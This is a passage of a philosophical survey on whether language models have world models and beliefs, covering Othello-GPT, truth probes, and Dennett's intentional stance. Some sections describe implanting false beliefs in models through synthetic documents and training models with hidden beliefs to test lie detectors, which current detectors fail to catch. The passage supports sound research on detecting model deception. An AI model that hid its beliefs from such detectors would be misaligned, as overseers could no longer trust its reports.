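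The training data probably explain much of the difference. A network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Championship players also avoid many legal moves, and Li and colleagues had far fewer championship games than synthetic ones. So the results count against the claim that accurate prediction always produces a coherent world model, while Othello-GPT shows that it sometimes does.

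### Kepler without Newton

Even a coherent world model may not help a network learn anything new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of the positions of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions of the positions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions.

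Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on a single mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

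This shows that the network didn't carry Newton's laws over to a new task, but it could still have had a model of orbits. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions, decades before Newton explained why they move that way.

The same research group tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on small sets of labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to games that reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one starting from random weights scored 0.71. Earlier training did help networks of other designs.

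When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. This bears on the teleosemantic question because it suggests that training selected for tracking what makes moves legal. The result seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' probes, which read nearly every disc in Othello-GPT. But the networks in this experiment trained on 1 million games, compared with Othello-GPT's 20 million, so they may not have learned the board as fully.

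Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the result on orbits to the way the positions had been coded. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so nothing in the code showed that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, the method that had recovered latitudes from Llama 2, to look for the coordinates in the network's representations of these words, and got a score of only about 0.86. A network without an accurate map of positions can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

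They trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the earlier positions so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions, the transformers fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With only the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newtonian forces. This makes sense, because over a short interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

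A network that receives only the last two positions in an orbit needs the acceleration to predict the next one, and the sun's gravity determines that acceleration. If the network receives a long stretch of the orbit, it can instead fit a curve and continue it.

The reply shows that the earlier failure wasn't a limit on transformers in general, although Liu and colleagues chose these conditions knowing which law they wanted the network to find. It also shows that a network can predict the same orbits in more than one way. Whether a network has a world model may therefore depend on which features of the world that model is supposed to include.

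### Old theories or new ones

A talk at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, considered whether philosophers should apply existing theories of representation unchanged to networks, adjust those theories, or develop new ones.

Its abstract argues that existing theories are unlikely to apply unchanged. These theories generally require a state to have causal connections with the world and to have acquired its function through natural selection. Most current networks receive texts and pictures that people made, and none evolved. A strict defender of these theories could deny that Othello-GPT has any representations, but would then have to explain why reading an activation as "the disc on D3 is mine" predicts so well what happens when researchers edit it.

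An adjusted theory could count training as a kind of selection, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, and allow networks to get information about the world through people. But if the people judging a network's answers think bats are blind, for example, training might select states for tracking those people's beliefs and not the world.

Othello-GPT largely avoids this difficulty because the moves and the rules determine the position, so a correct record of a game can't be wrong about where the discs are. People can write falsehoods about bats, so an adjusted theory that works for Othello-GPT might still fail for a language model.

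New theories developed for networks may turn out to be the old theories with adjustments if they rely on information and selection, and if they don't, researchers may lose their reason for using the methods of cognitive science on networks. The abstract nevertheless encourages philosophers to develop such theories, since nobody can judge one before seeing it.

The Othello experiments give some reason to try adjusting the old theories before replacing them. The concepts of information, use and selection all apply fairly clearly to the network, and the disagreements about its content resemble those about the frog's. Networks also make some of these disagreements easier to investigate. Nobody can rerun the frog's evolution in a world where flies aren't small and dark, but researchers could retrain Othello-GPT on a version of the game in which some discs never affect which moves are legal. If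 the new network didn't encode those discs, that would suggest that training preserves only what the network needs to predict legal moves.

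## The search for beliefs inside language models since 2022

Ordinary text, unlike a record of Othello moves, contains false sentences as well as true ones. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a language model might keep track of which are which because this helps it predict what comes next. Text that claims the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this an old misconception, while text that claims the Earth orbits the sun may go on to discuss the other planets. Since 2022 researchers have looked for activations that mark a sentence as true or false. If a model had such a mark and relied on it, a representationalist could use it to explain the difference between merely representing that Paris is in Japan and believing it.

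### Two ways to train a truth probe

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". They ran the sentences through a language model and trained a small network, called a probe, to label each one true or false from one layer's activations. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. With Meta's OPT-6.7B, probes on the best layer were right 71% of the time on average, from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. When they gave the model a few labelled examples and had it judge the sentences itself, it was right only 54% of the time.

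These probes need labels, so somebody must already know which sentences are true. A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had described a method that doesn't need them. It uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of these answers is right, and a researcher can know that without knowing anything about cats. The probe gives each version a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average over all pairs of

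(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. The right-hand term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability near 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No".

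Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, began with incorrectly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had started to output falsehoods while its beliefs stayed the same. But such prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so the result depends heavily on one model.

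The loss also can't determine which answer is true, because assigning 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No" gives the same loss as the reverse. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so the method could never score below 50%.

### What the probes had learned

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on sentences containing "not". Probes trained with labels on the last layer correctly classified 83% of scientific statements but only 41%, worse than guessing, of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53%.

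The unlabelled method did no better on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. On the last layer, their output averaged 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. They had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps the loss low because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it.

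Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. A probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for questions with a certain property, and the reverse for questions without it, because the two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. This holds for any property that some questions have and others lack.

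The proof shows only that such probes would have a perfect loss, not that training would produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Their probes fell to chance at telling good reviews from bad ones, and many identified the added word perfectly. In another test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. (The prompt stated that everyone copied Alice's answers, which made her opinion a good guide to the text that would come next.)

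Probes trained on labelled sentences have a related problem. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth or falsity is settled, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that most of the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detected any of those properties would look like a truth probe. Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth by using sentences such as "Bats are blind", which is widely believed but false. But to separate truth from what scientists accept, they would need sentences on which scientists are wrong, and they have no good way to label those.

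### Encoding the truth and believing it

Even a probe that detected only truth might not have found the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract the truth from a model's activations even though the model never uses them that way.

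Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model, like an encyclopaedia, can encode the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda without believing it, since all the model does is predict which words come next. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that what a system is trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and having accurate beliefs about the world helped them do so. Accurate beliefs might also help a model predict text. If Levinstein and Herrmann are right, a language model could have beliefs, but showing that one does requires evidence that it uses what it encodes.

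In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the averages as a candidate "truth direction". In large enough models, a direction found with one kind of statement often worked for others. For example, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could distinguish correct translations from Spanish from incorrect ones. They then gave a model several statements labelled true or false, followed by one without a label. When they shifted the activations for a false unlabelled statement along the truth direction, the model tended to label it true. Shifting the activations for a true statement the other way tended to make the model label it false.

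### Why "not" caused so much trouble

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation of the failures on negated sentences in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions that separate true from false statements. One works for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. In simplified numbers:

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
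|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

Training a probe only on sentences without "not" doesn't distinguish the general truth direction from the one that reverses under negation, since both separate true sentences from false ones. A probe that adds the values along the two directions separates the training sentences perfectly but gives 0 for negated sentences, whether they are true or false. A probe that relies mainly on the reversing direction gets negated sentences wrong, which would explain a score below 50%. Bürger and colleagues could isolate the general direction by training on both kinds of sentence, and their classifier labeled 94% of simple statements correctly.

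In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that some models had no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tended to have clearer ones. In models with a consistent direction, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on answers to questions. So the early probes failed on negation partly because of flaws in how they were trained, and perhaps partly because of limitations in the models.

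### Models that play a character

A harder problem arises when a model writes as someone else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight existing probes on these responses. Many failed to pick out the falsehoods, especially when the probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

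Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model could represent a claim as factual at the start of a long conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affected claims related to the conversation, and general knowledge stayed much the same.

An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't believe there is a dagger in front of him. If a brain scan registered "dagger" as true whenever he was on stage, we would conclude that it was measuring the play and not his beliefs. Similarly, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist may have some state that still tracks the facts, and the probes may have missed it. But the actor has a life outside the theatre, and it isn't obvious that a model has anything equivalent. Its beliefs might instead vary with the part it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues, whose results fit either view, suggest training probes on examples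 in which truth isn't correlated with other properties.

### Four conditions on belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
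| Coherence | It treats related sentences consistently, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same result as "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject |
| Use | It guides what the model outputs |

The evidence for accuracy is good, at least for simple statements. The evidence for coherence looks much stronger than it did in 2023, since newer probes can handle negation, though not in every model. Uniformity holds fairly well across subjects such as geography and arithmetic, but it is doubtful across characters and conversations. This matters because a belief that disappears whenever the model changes roles would not help predict its behaviour for long.

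The evidence for use is mixed. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's judgments of whether statements were true, but beliefs also guide action. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed, for example, will take another road. Few experiments have tested whether a truth direction has comparable effects on a model's behavior. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, credit Marks and Tegmark's results with meeting the accuracy and uniformity criteria, and note that Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence on use unclear.

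### Should beliefs have to be accurate?

Herrmann and Levinstein require a language model's beliefs to be accurate. This is an odd requirement, because people raised on false textbooks still believe what they read. They acknowledge that whoever controls a model's training data could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's evil demon, so they consider requiring only that its beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They reject this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do this better than merely reasonable ones.

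They compare their accuracy condition to Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter of a stranger's language has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Lewis's version allows for bad evidence. His interpreter should attribute to the speaker the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Lewis's version seems closer to what belief is. Accuracy is a sensible way to start looking for beliefs in a model trained on ordinary text, but it shouldn't be part of the definition of belief. A probe that is right about everything could be tracking either the facts or the model's beliefs about them, and researchers can tell which only where the model is wrong.

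### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can create such cases by deliberately training a model on false claims. In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on many artificial documents written as if a false claim were true, then measured how deeply the models held it. They tested whether the claim affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether the models maintained it when challenged or asked to examine their own answers, and whether probes showed that the models represented it similarly to claims learned in ordinary training.

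Suppose the documents give a bridge's length as twice the real figure. A model that has only learned to repeat the false length will give it when asked, but may still use the real length to estimate how much paint the bridge needs. If the model has something more like a belief, it should use the false length for that estimate too, and keep giving that length when someone questions it.

Claims implanted through documents often passed these tests, unlike claims that the researchers stated in the prompt or edited into the weights. But implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and the researchers could use probes to distinguish them from the model's ordinary knowledge. People also find it hard to believe something that conflicts with most of what they know, so this result looks more like evidence of belief than a failure of the method.

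When a probe groups an implanted falsehood with the model's genuine knowledge, it can't be detecting the truth, so these cases are better evidence that it detects belief than a high score on true sentences. The probe could still be detecting what the model's training documents agree on, but that may be close to what the model believes, since it learned everything from documents.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used implanted beliefs to test lie detectors. Testing a lie detector requires examples in which a model believes one thing and outputs another, but according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), many models trained for such tests lacked the intended beliefs. Cooney therefore trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the reasoning each model wrote before answering and in its behaviour on new tasks.

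Existing detectors did worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Scores dropped sharply for detectors that used the model's activations or the probabilities of its words. A detector that read the model's written reasoning still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. He concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

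### Measuring which answer dominates

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave priority to how a representation is used and dropped the requirement of truth. They were testing for one of a list of possible indicators of consciousness, one that requires a system to act on its beliefs and monitor them. They defined a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input.

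The researchers took an activation from the model while it was reasoning about a question and inserted it in place of the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model's continuation contained the word "Paris", they counted Paris as present in that activation. The belief dominance of Paris is the share of activations, across layers and positions in the text, in which it is present. For example, if Paris is present in 50 of 100 activations and New York in 20, their dominance scores are 0.5 and 0.2, a difference of 0.3 in favour of Paris.

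The researchers tested Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3 70B on two tasks. In one, the models had to answer a factual question after a misleading claim, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (The right answer is Paris.) In the other, they had to identify what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". The table gives the median difference on the factual task, where a positive number means the right answer was favoured.

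| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Wrong answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wrong answer credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Wrong answer credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

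The scores responded sensibly to evidence. A reliable source changed them more than Reddit did, and asserting the wrong answer changed them much more than mentioning it did. On both tasks, the model also tended to give the dominant answer.

To test whether dominance affects the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that contained the rejected answer but not the chosen one, and repeatedly added it to the model's activations while the model reasoned. This shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any such shift as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

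They also tested whether a model could report on its own dominance scores. They gave it 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without explaining the labels, and had it label new prompts. Guessing would get 33% right. On the factual task, Gemma got 42–48% right and Llama 46–54%. On the pronoun task, Gemma got 39–43% and Llama was barely above chance. When they inserted an activation for the wrong answer into Gemma on the factual task, leaving the prompt unchanged, the share of cases in which it rated that answer's dominance as high rose from 17% to 47%. So Gemma's labels depended partly on its internal state. This is some evidence of monitoring, but a model could learn to use an activation as a cue for the right label without representing it as a belief of its own.

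### Is "Paris" a belief?

A belief is an attitude to a proposition, and "Paris" isn't a proposition. An activation that makes a model produce the word "Paris" could be part of the thought that Auriol worked in Paris, the thought that he never went there, or no complete thought at all. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over many activations so that a passing mention, such as a denial, counts for little. Averaging wouldn't help if someone asked the model to name a city that is not the capital of France, because "London" might dominate its activations throughout without the model believing that London is the capital of France.

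The steering experiment has the same weakness. Adding an activation that contains "London" may make the model more likely to output "London" without changing what it represents about Auriol. A better test would be to change where the model represents Auriol as having worked and then ask it a different question, such as which language his neighbours probably spoke. Researchers would also need to find what connects "Auriol" with "Paris", as others found the tags that link names to countries.

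Even a complete proposition can be the object of many attitudes. Friedman and Duede cite the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it, where accepting it means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, whatever she believes. Acceptance guides what she does and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's test. But acceptance depends on the stakes and the situation, whereas belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across situations.

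Gemma's scores may reflect acceptance rather than belief. Its median score was −0.01 when it was instructed to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was instructed to treat the user as authoritative. Neither instruction contains evidence about facts such as the official language of a Finnish town, though a model could take the user's authority as a reason to think the user is right. Researchers could test whether the scores reflect acceptance or belief by changing the purpose of the answer while keeping the evidence the same. For example, they could ask the model first to play along with the user in a game and then to advise someone who is moving to the town.

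## The intentional stance as a measurable hypothesis

Most experiments on belief since 2022 have started from a model's activations, whereas Daniel Dennett would have started from its behaviour. On his view, Gemma believes that George Auriol worked in Paris if assuming it has this belief is a good way to predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned this idea into a statistical test that a model can fail.

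### The three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour, and *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies them to language models. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but would take far longer than a game. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the computer works as its makers intended, and can predict that it will make a legal move but not which one. An opponent who takes the intentional stance works out which beliefs and desires the computer ought to have, and then what a rational player with those beliefs and desires would do. If the computer's queen is under attack, the opponent assumes that the computer believes this and wants to keep the queen, and predicts that it will probably move her.

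Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He added that an interpreter should take this stance only if it predicts things that the other stances can't feasibly predict, and should attribute no more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat can't tell rooms, temperatures or boilers from other things, so by this rule it believes at most that "the something is too something", not that the room is too hot.

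Dennett told a story to answer the objection that a useful way of talking needn't be true. In it, Martians predict everything on Earth by physics. A woman on the phone agrees that her husband can bring his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation. They also miss that the listener would have been right whichever of countless routes the husband took.

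In 1991 Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of every detail, even if the description gets some details wrong. For example, a row of 1,000 dots might alternate between black and white, with ten mistakes. "Alternating, except in these ten places" is much shorter than a list of all the dots, and "alternating" alone is still 99% accurate. Dennett thought beliefs were patterns of this kind in behaviour. He also thought that an inner state counts as a representation because of its role in guiding a system that already behaves like a believer. Representationalists hold the reverse, that a system is a believer because it has the right representations.

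### What the interpreter may look at

In 1973, Davidson described an interpreter who meets Kurt, a speaker of a language she doesn't know. Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. What he says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, and she knows neither. Following the principle of charity, she assumes that his beliefs are mostly true, which lets her begin to work out what his words mean. She can then use those meanings to discover where he is wrong. Davidson later added desires, which raise the same difficulty, since someone who refuses a bet may doubt that he will win or may dislike betting. If two interpretations fit all the possible evidence equally well, Davidson thought there was no further fact about which was right, just as there is no fact about whether the temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

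Lewis's interpreter can also use facts about Karl's brain. Most of Lewis's rules for interpreting Karl concern what Karl does and what has happened to him, so the brain matters less than one might expect. But Lewis also held that a belief is an inner state with a certain causal role, which gives his interpreter a reason to look for that state. So Frankish classes Lewis's theory as "deep" and Davidson's and Dennett's as "shallow".

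Block described his lookup-table machine in 1981 as an objection to theories that attribute intelligence based on behaviour alone. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with what the person has typed so far, and prints the next line. It converses as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

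Dennett usually responded that Block's machine could not exist. Suppose there are 20 exchanges and just 1,000 sensible things a person might type each time. The table would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But a machine that is possible in principle is enough to counter the claim that belief *consists in* patterns of behaviour. Still, the size of the table means that any real system that can converse freely for an hour must work in some other way. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of belief even if belief doesn't consist in behaviour.

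The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be a complete table of conversations. But it could have memorised replies on some subjects, and a tester can try only a few prompts. Examining the network's internal states helps to show whether the pattern will continue. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic in which Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". When the group suppressed the feature, Claude ended the line with "habit". An interpretationist can use this as evidence about what the model would do in cases nobody has tried. A representationalist would also count a state that comes before the words and helps to produce them as part of what an intention is.

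### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. Each case has an unknown with two possible values. In one domain, the model receives a patient's details, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it receives part of a game of Werewolf, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it receives the materials from a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

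The model received 16 separate prompts about each case. In three, it had to estimate how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. It answered one with a number, another with one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the third with one of five ranges. The other 13 prompts required a decision. In one, the model simply had to decide whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 set the terms in three ways that should make no difference to someone who only wants the best average result.

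| Screen if the probability is at least | Points a bet wins if the patient is ill (it loses 1 if not) | Cost of missing the disease (a needless screening costs 1) | Best choice for someone 15% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Screen, or bet |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Screen, or bet |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Don't |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | Don't |

For example, at 15% the nine-point bet wins 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, and the four-point bet loses 0.25.

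Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers about a patient. It stands for the model's degree of belief that he is ill. For each decision,

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z* / (1 − *z*). They fit α and β to each prompt using other cases. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, the test would be worthless. The digits of a single number could encode any 16 answers, however erratic, and every system would pass.

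One patient is a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose the model screens him when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. We can compare three possible values of *z* using invented values of β = 3 for both prompts, and α = 6.6 for the 10% prompt and 4.2 for the 20% prompt. For *z* = 0.15, logit(*z*) is about −1.73, so the formula for the 10% prompt gives 6.6 − 5.2 = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80.

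| Possible belief | Chance of "yes" at 10% | Chance of "no" at 20% | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A belief of 0.15 explains the two decisions best. An observer can predict that the model will give a number near 0.15 when asked for a probability, and that it will probably accept the nine-point bet and decline the four-point one. The real method does the same for all values of *z* between 0 and 1, and accounts for how common each value is among the other cases.

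### What the test found

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number to the formula didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

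A harder test excluded a whole way of setting the terms, such as the bets, or a whole domain when fitting the formula. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two of the domains still predicted decisions in the third accurately. The predictions became considerably worse for weaker models, which also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other terms. That might be a failure to follow instructions or, as Smolin and Wilder note, an aversion to risk. Davidson's difficulty with bets arises again here, because the prompts specify what the model should want so that its beliefs can be inferred from its choices, and this works only if the model adopts those wants.

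The test allows for false beliefs. A model that wrongly believes a patient is healthy passes if all 16 of its answers fit that belief. This is an advantage over the truth probes, which researchers mostly judged by whether the probes labelled sentences correctly.

### Beliefs or successful predictions

For Dennett, the results would be good evidence that the capable models have beliefs about kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder don't claim this much, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The test also couldn't have refuted Dennett, because when a weak model fails, an interpretationist can conclude that it has no such beliefs, or only rough ones. The test shows which models meet Dennett's standard for belief, but not whether that standard is right.

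Someone who is unsure about the standard should still give the results some weight. Lederman and Mahowald make this point about the names that models invent. Suppose a reader is 30% confident in interpretationism, and the results raise her confidence that a certain model meets its standard from 50% to 90%. If the results provide no information about the rival theories, she should become 12 percentage points more confident that the model has beliefs (0.3 × 0.4).

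The results are less impressive if a simpler description predicts the answers equally well. A hospital calculator that works out a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. By Dennett's rule of parsimony, it wouldn't count as a believer, because the design stance already predicts everything it does. A critic could test whether the same is true of language models by trying to predict their decisions directly from each patient's age and illnesses. If this worked as well, the hidden number would add nothing to the prediction. The success across domains makes that less likely, since a formula based on age and illness couldn't predict decisions about werewolves.

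Representationalists want to know what inside the model corresponds to *z*. Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, but the 16 prompts test only the dispositions. Because every prompt asked the model to reason before it answered, the model may have estimated the patient's risk afresh each time, without any lasting state that represented it. To test for such a state, researchers could look for an activation that tracks *z*, increase it, and see whether the model gives a higher probability, accepts more bets and screens more patients. If each answer needed its own intervention, the model would have 16 separate dispositions that happen to agree, and a representationalist would not count those as a belief.

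The weaker models raise the opposite worry. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children often behave erratically and nobody doubts that they have minds. Smolin and Wilder are similarly cautious. The weaker models' decisions still vary with the hidden number, so these models may have degrees of belief that they don't reliably convert into probabilities.

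### Role play and the chat game

Murray Shanahan accepts everyday talk of what a chatbot believes. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares it to saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. But he objects to taking such talk literally when the chatbot can't check anything. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A simple chatbot can discuss the pot but can't look inside. The models in Smolin and Wilder's test had the same limitation because none could order a blood test. Shanahan thinks this caution matters less as systems gain ways of consulting the world, so he could take the same results more literally from a model that could examine the patient.

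*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that one can view a language model as a simulator that produces characters. On that view, the 15% estimate might belong to a cautious doctor the model is playing. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because a well-played character is also predictable. The distinction between model and character would matter if the model gave different estimates when it played someone else.

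Frankish accepts Dennett's standard and agrees that language models have many beliefs. He asked ChatGPT a series of questions about Balzac's wedding, including where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. The belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, predicted the answers, even though the questions took many forms.

But Frankish thinks a language model has only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would. People want to inform or warn each other because they have needs that others can help them meet, but a language model has no needs. The desire to play is enough to predict its replies, so by Dennett's rule of parsimony we shouldn't attribute any other basic desire to it. On this account, a model that recommends screening does so because it believes the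 patient may be ill, but its aim is to make a good move in the game rather than to help the patient.

Frankish considers the objection that the model's beliefs might then be about sentences rather than the world, for example that "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to output. He suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies, in which case a shallow theory treats them as equivalent. A representationalist can't accept this so easily, because a state that represents a town has a different content from one that represents a sentence.

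### Who the believer would be

The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and what a user writes in one normally has no effect on the others. If there are beliefs here, it isn't obvious what has them.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and design, wherever they run | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | A conversation can move between servers, and a server can handle many conversations |
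| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The service may switch to another model partway through |
| Thread | A conversation's successive instances, even of different models | A new model inherits only the text |
| Persona | A stable character with its own values and traits | One conversation may contain several |

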